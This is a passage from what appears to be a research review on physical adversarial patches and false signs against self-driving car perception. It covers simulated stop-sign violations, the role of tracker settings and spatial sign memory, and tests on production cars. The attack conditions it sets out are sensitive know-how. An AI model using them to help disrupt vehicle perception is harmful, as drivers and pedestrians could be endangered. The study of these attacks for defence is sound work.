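*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the scene instead of the camera. Its patch responds to coloured light shining on it or to a nearby object, such as a traffic cone. One version switched between two effects under different colours of light. It counted as successful only if it produced both effects and stayed harmless without the light. In simulation, it succeeded in 71.9% to 85.9% of cases, depending on the detector. In physical tests on a closed campus road, this fell to between 36.7% and 48.7%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the real colours didn't match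 the simulated ones, and they found the light less effective in daytime.

Their cameras were a depth camera, an action camera and an iPhone. Neither *L-HAWK* nor *SwitchPatch* used the driving camera of a production car. The dashcam in *L-HAWK* comes closest, since it is sold for vehicles, but it only records video.

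## From a missed detection to a broken traffic rule, from 2020

Most of the tests described so far counted the frames in which a detector made a mistake. A car's tracker and planner process those frames before it brakes or drives on, and from about 2020 researchers began to measure how many of the mistakes affect its driving. At first, patches that hid a stop sign in more than half of all frames never made a simulated car run the sign at ordinary city speeds. Later patches did, even though some hid it in fewer frames than a patch that had failed.

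### Losing a sign that the tracker has found

Trackers differ in how long they keep a track of a sign after detections stop. The chain that Shen and colleagues built starts a track after four detections and deletes it after 40 misses in a row, values they took from a research paper on tracking. Apollo uses four and six, and Autoware, another open driving system, uses three and five. At 20 frames a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds.

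A single detection restarts the count of misses, so a hiding attack that works in most frames can still fail. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) estimated that fooling the detector in 98% of frames might not be enough to affect the tracker. If each frame independently has a 98% chance of a miss, the chance of 40 misses in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If the attack works in 90% of frames, the chance falls to 1.5%. Under Apollo's rule of six misses, the 90% attack would have a 53% chance of deleting the track, so the outcome depends on the tracker's settings as well as the patch.

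The timing of the misses matters too, because a car must detect a sign before reaching its braking point. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The table gives that distance for the comfortable deceleration Shen and colleagues assumed and for a hard stop, along with the distance the car covers while the tracker counts misses.

| Speed | Comfortable stop (3.4 m/s²) | Hard stop (6.0 m/s²) | Covered in 6 misses | Covered in 40 misses |
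|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | 9 m |
| 15 mph | 7 m | 4 m | 2 m | 13 m |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 10 m | 3 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 15 m | 4 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 36 m | 20 m | 5 m | 31 m |

Misses inside the stopping distance do harm only if they last long enough to delete the track while the car is still braking.

The length of the gaps in detection therefore matters separately from the overall share of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) showed this in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The simulated misses were ordinary errors, but an attack that makes a car lose sight of an object leaves it in the same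 position.

A perception error can affect a car's braking without causing harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates collision rates from perception error rates, accounts for errors that other components or the traffic situation mask. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law without hitting anything. Most stop-sign studies count this as a successful attack, so their violation rates are not crash rates.

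### Three attacks in 45 conditions

In a 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the work on attacks and defences for driving AI included a system-level test. In earlier surveys of related fields, the figure was 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition. To make such tests easier, Shen's team built PASS, a platform that runs a complete software chain in a closed loop in a driving simulator.

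The first test used a stop sign on a straight city road and three known attacks, ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. It covered 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter made the car drive past the sign without stopping, but only at 10 miles per hour.

ShapeShifter did very well by the usual measure of missed detections. At 25 miles per hour, at noon in clear weather, the detector missed the sign in every frame within 10 metres and in 88% of frames within 20. The car still stopped in every run, because the tracker keeps a sign until the detector has missed it 40 times. At 10 miles per hour, the car covers 9 metres during those 40 misses and needs 3 more to brake, so the sign must disappear at least 12 metres away to cause a violation. That distance rises to 20 metres at 15 miles per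 hour and about 41 metres at 25. ShapeShifter worked best at close range, which was enough only at the slowest speed.

Shen and colleagues ran the test with three versions of the software. In two of them, the car estimated its distance from the sign using a map or the sign's apparent size, and ShapeShifter worked at 10 miles per hour in both. The third also combined the camera's detections with a map that listed the sign, and the car stopped at every speed tested.

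The SIB result is weaker than the other two because the team could not reproduce SIB and instead made the simulator drop detections at the rates that Zhao and colleagues had published. For the other two, the team placed the altered signs in the simulated scene and ran the detectors on the simulated camera's images.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the simulator was realistic. They drove towards a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 miles per hour on a closed road and compared the detector's confidence with its confidence in a simulated approach. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They considered this realistic enough for testing attacks. However, confidence usually changes with distance, so part of the correlation could come from simply getting closer to the sign. The check also covered only one attack, at the only speed where it had succeeded.

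### Known patches at 25 to 35 miles per hour

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues combined their roadside video with a simulated car. They measured how often each detector found a full-size printed copy of an altered sign in each of nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames per band. They then ran the simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The simulator supplied a correct detection in every frame, and a program randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates.

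The table gives the average share of frames in which each detector missed the altered sign. The figures for an ordinary sign are calculated from the detection rates that Wang and colleagues published. The last column covers ten runs at each of three speeds.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Violations, 25 to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66% | 0% |
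| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

On the YOLO detectors, most of each average comes from misses at long range, which also happen with an ordinary sign. At closer range, where the car needs to detect the sign, the patches had little effect on most of the detectors. The Faster R-CNN result is a poor test of SIB, because Wang and colleagues used the original stickers on a different version of the detector and suspected that the patch had transferred badly.

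Wang and colleagues say that the zeros hold where the car performs well with an ordinary sign. Their later comparisons include only cases where the car never ran an ordinary sign, which excludes YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35. The zeros for those detectors at those speeds are therefore hard to interpret. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

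### Six misses in a row

Wang and colleagues explain the zeros with the example of SIB on YOLO v3 at 30 miles per hour. They put the braking distance at about 15 metres, which corresponds to a hard stop at 6 metres per second squared. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so it missed it in 9.6%. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of six in a row is

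0.096⁶ ≈ 0.00000078,

or slightly less than one in a million. The patch would almost never delete a track under Apollo's rule, and a tracker that waits for 40 misses would be safer still.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. At 20 frames a second, a car at 30 miles per hour moves 67 centimetres between frames, so consecutive frames look similar, and glare or a bad angle that causes one miss will probably cause another. Suppose the detector still misses 9.6% of frames overall, but a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time. The chance that six given consecutive frames are all misses is then 0.096 × 0.8⁵, or about 3%, which is roughly 40,000 times higher than if misses were independent. If a miss is followed by another half the time, the chance is 0.3%.

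The simulation could not show this effect because it deleted detections separately in each frame. Wang and colleagues published rates for each band but not the lengths of the gaps, so it is uncertain how clustered their misses were. The PASS result for RP2 does not depend on treating frames separately, because the detector in that test ran on pictures of the altered sign. However, the tracker in that test dropped a sign only after 40 misses, so the result is weaker evidence about a tracker that drops one after six.

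The calculation also assumes that the tracker has already found the sign. YOLO v3 almost never detected SIB's altered sign beyond 25 metres, and detected it in only 38.2% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. A tracker that needs four detections in a row has about 15 frames to get them before the car reaches 15 metres. If misses are independent, it fails in roughly 6% to 10% of approaches. This is far more likely than losing an existing track, but still consistent with no violations in ten runs. Clustered misses could lower the failure rate, because detections would also come in longer sequences.

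### Patches made with the whole car in mind

Wang and colleagues then made new patches that accounted for the rest of the driving system, and tested them the same way. The table gives the violation rates, which were 0% for the earlier patches in every case shown. Dashes mark the combinations that the team left out because the car did not stop reliably for an ordinary sign.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
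|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The share of frames in which the detectors missed the sign rose much less, from 71.2% to 87.8% on YOLO v2, from 53.3% to 70.4% on YOLO v3 and from 41.0% to 62.3% on YOLO v5. The new patch for YOLO v5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the old patch for YOLO v2, but it made the car run the sign in every test at 35 miles per hour, while the old YOLO v2 patch never did so at 25. A success rate averaged over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of what a car will do.

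Higher speeds help the attacker because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where it is smaller and easier to hide. At 25 miles per hour, a hard stop takes about 10 metres, and YOLO v5 still found the sign in about 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so the car stopped every time. The 10% in the table came only after a further change to the patch.

This overturned the impression that patches cannot affect a complete driving system, but did not show that they affect cars on the road. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, filming took place on sunny days, and detections were again deleted at random instead of following the real pattern of misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the attack would work on a real driving system.

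They also simulated a pedestrian wearing the patterned T-shirt that Xu and colleagues had designed. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with the original pattern, and in 82% with a pattern designed for the whole system. With YOLO v5 at 30 miles per hour, the rate rose from 10% to 80%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole car therefore holds for stop signs but not for pedestrians.

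The team added the shirt pattern digitally to real video and gave no collision rates for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. The missing comparison matters most for YOLO v2, which detects stop signs only at short range and may also miss distant people. With the original shirt, the car using YOLO v2 hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 miles per hour. The simulated car also used only a camera, and lidar might have detected the person.

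### Tracker settings, braking and frame rate

Wang and colleagues repeated the test for YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour with three sets of tracker settings and two braking rates. The table gives the violation rates.

| Tracker settings | Braking | Earlier patch | System-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (4 detections, 6 misses) | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
| Apollo | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Autoware (3 detections, 5 misses) | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
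| Autoware | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| Research tracker (4 detections, 40 misses) | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |
| Research tracker | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The earlier patch caused no violations when the car braked hard, but it caused some with every tracker when the car braked gently. The study's main finding, that known patches do not make cars run stop signs, therefore depends partly on how hard the car brakes. A gentle stop from 35 miles per hour takes 36 metres. Between 35 and 40 metres, YOLO v5 detected an ordinary sign in only 25.3% of frames, so a gently braking car might have run some ordinary signs too. Wang and colleagues give no figures for ordinary signs with gentle braking.

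The differences between trackers are harder to interpret. The tracker with the longest memory did worse than Apollo's, 40% against 20%, but with ten runs in each cell the gap is two runs. A long memory also doesn't help if the tracker hasn't found the sign by the time the car should start braking.

Trackers count in frames, so a slower detector delays them. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one of the system-aware patches to test a defence that runs several networks at once. On a small onboard computer, one detector processed 66.9 frames a second, and ten together processed 5.4. At 5.4 frames a second, four detections take about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels nearly 12 metres. At 20 frames a second, it travels about 3 metres. A defence that finds the sign more often can therefore make the car react later. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues also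 designed a version that runs the extra networks only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

Cao and colleagues, however, thought that attacks at longer distances were unlikely to cause much risk, so they tested their pedestrian patches only at close range. They filmed a person holding a printed patch from a car that approached at about 7 km/h, starting 20 metres away. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, and missed them completely when the sheet carried the patch.

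At 7 km/h a car can stop comfortably in about 60 centimetres, so it covers almost the whole approach before it has to brake, and the misses that matter are at close range. At 30 miles per hour most of those misses would come too late to make a difference. The two views therefore apply at different speeds, and Cao and colleagues' test is little evidence of what would happen on a city street. They also tested the detector without a tracker.

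### False signs and traffic lights

A tracker's rules favour appearing attacks over hiding attacks, but earlier appearing attacks still failed at the system level. Ma and colleagues tested generated posters in a simulator with the standard PASS settings. The car stopped for a sign that wasn't there in every trial with their own poster and in none with posters from earlier methods.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) found a similar gap with a patch that a simulated pedestrian carried. The driving software reported more stop signs than pedestrians, but in ten runs of each version the car never stopped because of a false sign. The car used an end-to-end driving model, in which the reported signs don't necessarily control the brakes, so the tracker's rules may not explain why the attack failed.

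Junctions often have several traffic lights, which adds another safeguard. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested printed patches against the traffic-light software of a self-driving research car. When a patch affected only one of several lights that applied to the car, the software still chose the right manoeuvre because its readings of the other lights overrode the false one. The patches sometimes worked while the car was driving itself, mostly from further away, but weakened or failed as it came closer. An early misreading does little harm if the car reads the light correctly before it needs to start braking.

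### How errors die between modules

The 2025 survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues examines why so many attacks fail to change how the car drives. For each type of attack, they drew a graph that runs from the physical attack, through errors in each part of the software, to the effect on the road, with conditions at each step. A patch that hides a road sign breaks a traffic rule only if the car misses the sign in nearly every frame, the scene suits the attack and the car has no map data on the sign. The graph for *TPatch*, a patch activated by sound, has the same conditions on scene and map. A patch that hides a vehicle or a person also requires the car to rely on its camera alone.

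Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (working out where the car is), only four were tested on a system that combined several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues call for more such tests.

They also warn that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a complete car. Real systems have extra rules that can remove an error. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other road users before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would then fail. PASS and the 2023 study included a planner and a controller but also assembled their software from separate parts, so their violation rates may be higher or lower than those of a commercial car.

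The graphs are based on expert judgement, not measurement. Fifteen researchers in the field each checked the graph for a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every point. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs dealt with uncertainty.

Errors can also grow as they pass through the software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues used recorded driving data and changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's track and history. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle was going. The detector still found an object in the right place throughout, so a test that counted only missed objects would have recorded no failure. The team changed the label in software and did not show that a printed pattern could do the same on a road.

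### Attacks aimed at the tracker

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* proposed the first attack on a tracker that follows many objects. The attack shifts the detector's box slightly over a few frames, so that the tracker gives the object a false direction of travel. According to Shen and colleagues, attacks on trackers can make a parked car seem to move into the lane or a car ahead seem to leave the road. The planner might then brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. This kind of attack avoids the main obstacle for a hiding attack, which must make the detector miss an object in many frames before the tracker drops it.

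Later work has mostly studied trackers without a car. *PapMOT* (2025) used printed patches to disrupt the tracking of pedestrians in digital and physical tests, and left driving scenes for future work. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) examined simulated driving scenes, where attacks on the image split continuous tracks and created false ones. It argues that researchers should measure attacks by their effect on tracks, because the rest of the car receives tracks.

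Older trackers match each new box to a predicted position, whereas newer ones use a single network that carries a learned memory of each object from frame to frame. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five of the newer trackers on two collections of pedestrian videos. They measured a standard tracking score out of 100, which combines how well a tracker finds people with how consistently it identifies each one.

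Newer trackers resist some of the older attacks but not all of them. On the more crowded videos, two older attacks designed for conventional trackers barely affected one of the new trackers, lowering its score from 59.6 to 58.3 and 58.9. A third older attack, which floods the tracker with false detections, lowered it to 29.3, and one of the team's own attacks lowered it to 29.6. The team's attacks did better against trackers with a long-term memory. One such tracker's score fell from 69.6 to 37.7, compared with 44.5 under the best older attack.

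A tracker's learned memory can prolong an error. In one sequence, a single altered frame made the tracker drop every pedestrian, and it began to find them again only 15 frames later, although the frames in between were normal. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a 20-frame-per-second camera would cover 10 metres in that time. A conventional tracker that deletes a track only after 40 missed detections would have kept all its tracks through that gap.

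Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated the blur that sound causes in a stabilized camera, within the limits that earlier teams had measured on phones. Blurring three frames at a time lowered tracking scores by 5 to 19 points, depending on the tracker and the videos. This extends the sound attacks from single frames to tracking, but only in simulation. The attacks required full access to the tracker and about three seconds of computing per frame, which is far too slow for live video. The test videos show pedestrians, and no car was involved, so the effect on braking is unknown.

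## Tests on cars sold to the public, from 2019

The violation rates measured in simulators apply to software that researchers assembled themselves. Cars on sale run closed software, so a few teams have tested them from outside by putting altered or false signs in front of the car and watching how it responded. Hiding attacks have mostly failed in these tests. In the largest test, on four car models, two combinations of patch and car function worked every time and 28 never did. False signs have worked much more often, but only in small tests. Most of the results come from what the dashboard showed, not from how the car drove.

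### One car at a time

In 2019, Nir Morgulis and three colleagues at Harman International, which supplies electronics to car makers, ran one of the earliest such tests, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They drove an unnamed car round a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past ordinary and altered speed limit signs, and recorded how the car read them from its internal data network. They chose speed limits because most commercial systems at the time recognized no other signs. The test was black-box, meaning the team had no access to the car's sign-recognition model, so they computed the patterns on their own sign classifiers and relied on those patterns to fool the car too.

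About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The team had first shown about 1,500 designs on a television screen to a classifier that it had not used to make them. About 100 passed, and the team printed a hand-picked selection of those, so the 40% applies only to preselected designs. The team had initially expected fewer than 5% of its designs to work on a car.

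The 40% also depends on what the team counted as a success. This included times when the car's sign recognition froze for about a minute. When the car did not react to a sign at all, the team counted a failure, because it considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence. In a hiding attack, the attacker wants the car not to react, so the figure can't be compared with later tests on hiding.

The security company McAfee got a car to change its speed by altering a speed limit sign. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The team used its own sign classifier to help design four stickers that made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. It then tried fewer and fewer stickers, and found that one short strip of black tape on the number was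 enough.

According to The Register (2020), the Model X misread the taped sign in 25 of 43 tests, or 58%. When the driver double-tapped a lever, these cars set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. After a misreading, the cruise control always adopted the wrong speed and the car began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but in McAfee's account the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

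Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would make a person read 85 too, and that Mobileye had not designed the camera for autonomous driving. The company added that driverless cars would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. The objection has some merit, because the tape was not a computed pattern and it changed the shape of the number itself. However, a driver who misread the sign would probably still doubt a limit of 85 on a road where everyone else was doing 35, and the Tesla's cruise control made no such check.

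The affected equipment was already old in 2020. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020), and its newest cars apparently did not use sign recognition. Tesla acknowledged the problem but said it would not fix it in that generation of hardware. McAfee could not fool Mobileye's latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, though it described this testing as very limited. It called the work "highly academic at this time".

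Mobileye took a similar position when a security group at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project false signs. Company executives said that this was not "spoofing", a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognize as an attack. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the projections worked best in the late afternoon and at night, and reasonably often in brighter conditions. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) also found that a sign projected from a drone could make a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit, issue a false sign notification. A camera that accepts any picture of a sign needs some other way to judge whether the sign belongs there.

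Morgulis and colleagues report that Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing its camera a noise pattern on a screen. They say the lab also found that stickers on the road might create a false lane, but had not shown this in real driving conditions. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2020 that stickers had made a Tesla veer into the wrong lane in traffic. This probably refers to the same research, but Morgulis and colleagues' description does not support so strong a claim.

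### Four car models and thirty combinations

By 2024 two teams had tested printed hiding or appearing attacks on a production car, each using a single model and running each attack only once. Jia and colleagues had reported that their FTE attack fooled an unnamed car, and another team had tried false signs on a Tesla. Wang and colleagues, who had simulated stop-sign attacks in 2023, then tested whether such results held more widely. They presented their findings at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

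The team tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, labeled C1 to C4. They are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the team agreed with the makers not to reveal which four. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limits, and C2 recognizes both, which gives five functions to attack. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car the five brands sold, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

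Wang and colleagues used three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because only these had fooled detectors they weren't designed for in physical tests. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three. On the original detectors, the rebuilt attacks roughly matched or beat the published success rates, reaching 60.5% for RP2 (published 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (published 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (published 98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

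For the cars, the team computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two source detectors and five functions make 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign before the car passed it. The cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the limit at that point. With ordinary signs, all five functions worked in every run.

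The table compares the success rates that the original papers reported on unfamiliar detectors with the results on the cars.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign function. One used the RP2 pattern made on Faster R-CNN and the other used the SIB pattern made on YOLO v5, and each worked in all three runs. When the team swapped the source detectors, both attacks failed in all three runs. C2 read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The team reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer and informed the makers of the other cars.

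Published transfer rates did not reliably predict success on the cars. FTE had the highest rate but never worked, while RP2 had the lowest but fooled C2 every time. FTE may have looked more transferable than it was because all its test detectors were trained on the same photographs. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% also mixes two measures, since the published rates are shares of video frames and the rate on the cars is a share of whole approaches to a sign.

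Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The results are more convincing taken together, because a combination that worked half the time would give a mixed result in three quarters of such tests, and none of the 30 did. More runs would have been hard to arrange, since the full set of signs already took over two hours per car and the light changes during an afternoon.

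### Cars that remember a sign by its place

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars use spatial memorization. Once such a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. An ordinary tracker deletes a sign after a few seconds without a detection.

The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, and C2's stop sign stayed on the display until that point. C1 did not keep the sign in memory in any trial.

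Trackers already make hiding attacks harder than appearing attacks, and this memory widens the gap. A car can store a sign, real or false, after detecting it for a second or less, and it then keeps the sign for the rest of the approach.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two simple measures. Divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let x be the chance that the attack succeeds in any one segment. Then

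hiding attack: xᵐ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

A hiding attack has to succeed in all m segments, so its chance of success is xᵐ. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one, so its chance is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and an appearing attack in 96.9%. The table gives more examples.

| Success in one segment | Hiding, 2 segments | Hiding, 5 segments | Appearing, 2 segments | Appearing, 5 segments |
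|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 75% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When x varies along the approach, the measure for hiding multiplies the separate rates, so a low rate on one stretch can make an attack fail despite a high average. The team applied this measure to the three hiding attacks, using printed signs filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. In the table, "own detector" is the one the original team attacked, and "other detectors" is the average over six it did not attack.

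| Attack | Own detector, share of frames | Own detector, with memory | Other detectors, share of frames | Other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign from its own detector in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. FTE was weak between 15 and 20 metres, where it worked in 3.1% of frames.

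The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the measure takes memory into account. On the detector it was made for, SIB's hiding pattern worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing poster, but with memory the poster scored 87.6% and the pattern 45.1%. On other detectors the gap was wider, at 64.2% against 12.4%. Some refinements also help much less when memory is counted. Adding Zhao and colleagues' design for making false signs work over a wider range of distances to an RP2 poster raised the share of successful frames by 22 percentage points, but the estimate with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

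Both formulas treat the segments as independent, but successes and failures probably cluster, as missed frames do. If the segments always succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would succeed at the rate x. The true gap between hiding and appearing is therefore probably smaller than the formulas suggest. For the same x, though, appearing is never harder than hiding, because it needs success in at least one segment while hiding needs success in all of them.

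For altering attacks such as McAfee's tape, Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. For the attack to work, the car has to misread a speed limit sign in the last segment before passing it if later readings replace earlier ones, and in the first segment if they don't. They did not test which rule the cars follow.

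### Memory or failed transfer

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization might be one major reason for the low success rate on cars, but their results show that it can't be the whole explanation.

| Car and function | Remembers signs by place | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
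| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

None of the six combinations fooled C1, which does not remember signs, and both successes were on a car that does. Memory is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The attacks on C1 most likely failed because the patterns did not transfer, meaning that they did not hide the sign from its detector well enough.

The comparison is uncertain because the shortest wait in the memory experiment was 20 seconds, and C1 could have a memory that lasts 10 or 15 seconds. At 5 mph a car covers 45 metres in 20 seconds, which is most of the approach, so a memory slightly shorter than 20 seconds would have protected C1 almost as well as spatial memorization.

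C2's stop-sign function gives stronger evidence for failed transfer. The six combinations used the same car, memory, speed and type of sign and differed only in their patterns, yet two patterns always worked and four never did. Memory may still have exaggerated the difference between the patterns. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and the car needs one second to store it, an approach at 5 mph contains about 13 one-second segments. Under the formula, a pattern that succeeds in 99% of segments hides the sign in 87% of approaches, while one that succeeds in 80% of segments hides it in only 5% of approaches. A moderate difference between two patterns then looks like the difference between always and never, which would also explain why no combination gave a mixed result.

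The slow test speed therefore made signs harder to hide. At 30 mph the same 30 metres contain only about two segments, so a pattern that succeeds in 90% of segments would hide the sign in 79% of approaches, compared with 24% at 5 mph. Some of the 28 failures might have been successes on an ordinary road. A slow speed instead favours false signs, because they have more chances to register.

Wang and colleagues' estimate for unfamiliar detectors, an average of 12.6%, is not directly comparable to the 6.67% they measured on the cars. They calculated the estimate for 25 to 35 mph, and their formula gives a much lower figure at 5 mph. This weakens their argument that the closeness of the two numbers is a sign that memory matters.

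Maps are an unlikely explanation. The team put up its signs temporarily on a roof, where no map would list them, and the tested brands' websites and manuals mention only the camera as a source for sign recognition. Other explanations are hard to check because the software is closed. The team suggests, without evidence, that C2's maker may have tuned its stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or may use an older network because new designs take years to reach production.

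A sign missing from the dashboard also does not show that the car would have run it, because a person was driving and could see the sign, and the team did not measure whether any car would have braked. The test can also understate the danger. If C2 detects a stop sign at the last moment, the sign appears on the dashboard before the car passes it, so the test counts the attack as failed. At 30 mph a hard stop takes about 15 metres, so a car that relied on that detection would cross the line if it first found the sign 8 metres away. Of the printed-sign tests on production cars, only McAfee's recorded a change in the car's speed, and there the driver had to switch on the feature.

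### False signs on two production cars

The prediction that false signs should work better than hidden ones has since been tested once, on a small scale. In November 2025 Ma and colleagues tried their generated posters on the sign recognition of two cars from unnamed leading brands. Because one of the cars can't detect stop signs, they tested both with a poster meant to be read as a 5 km/h limit. They also tested the other car with a poster meant to be read as a "Children Crossing" warning. They drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster straight ahead or off to the side. A person in the back seat checked whether the sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory.

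The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. The test was again black-box, so the posters transferred to the car's system, which most hiding patterns had failed to do. Spatial memorization probably helped. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with such a memory could register their stop-sign poster every time even at night, when a detector found it in only 47.8% of frames. At that rate, the chance of detecting the poster in at least one of five independent segments is 96%.

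The team also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% took the new poster for a real sign, while 90% thought a genuine sign was real. Mobileye's reply to McAfee, that a person would make the same mistake, therefore mostly does not apply here. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still find it odd.

The team does not describe testing the cars with a similar poster that lacked the computed features. In its digital tests, leaving out the step that steers the image generator towards fooling the detector cut success from over 80% to less than 1%, which suggests that the computation matters. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two commercial systems and two types of sign. In the tests on cars, they also recorded only what the display showed. The simulated car that braked for their stop-sign poster ran research software.

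Evidence on obstacles comes mainly from video makers. In 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer with a YouTube channel, put up a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and a Tesla drove through it. InsideEVs reported that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but later wrote that Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software was "supposedly" active, so it is unclear which system failed. Another video maker, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with two Teslas and got mixed results, which Carscoops attributes to newer versions of the driving software.

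The wall was an ordinary painting rather than an adversarial patch, and the video makers did only a few uncontrolled runs. Even so, a production car acted on a perception error in those runs, which could not be seen in the dashboard tests. Lidar could have measured this obstacle, but Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone.

### Interference on public roads

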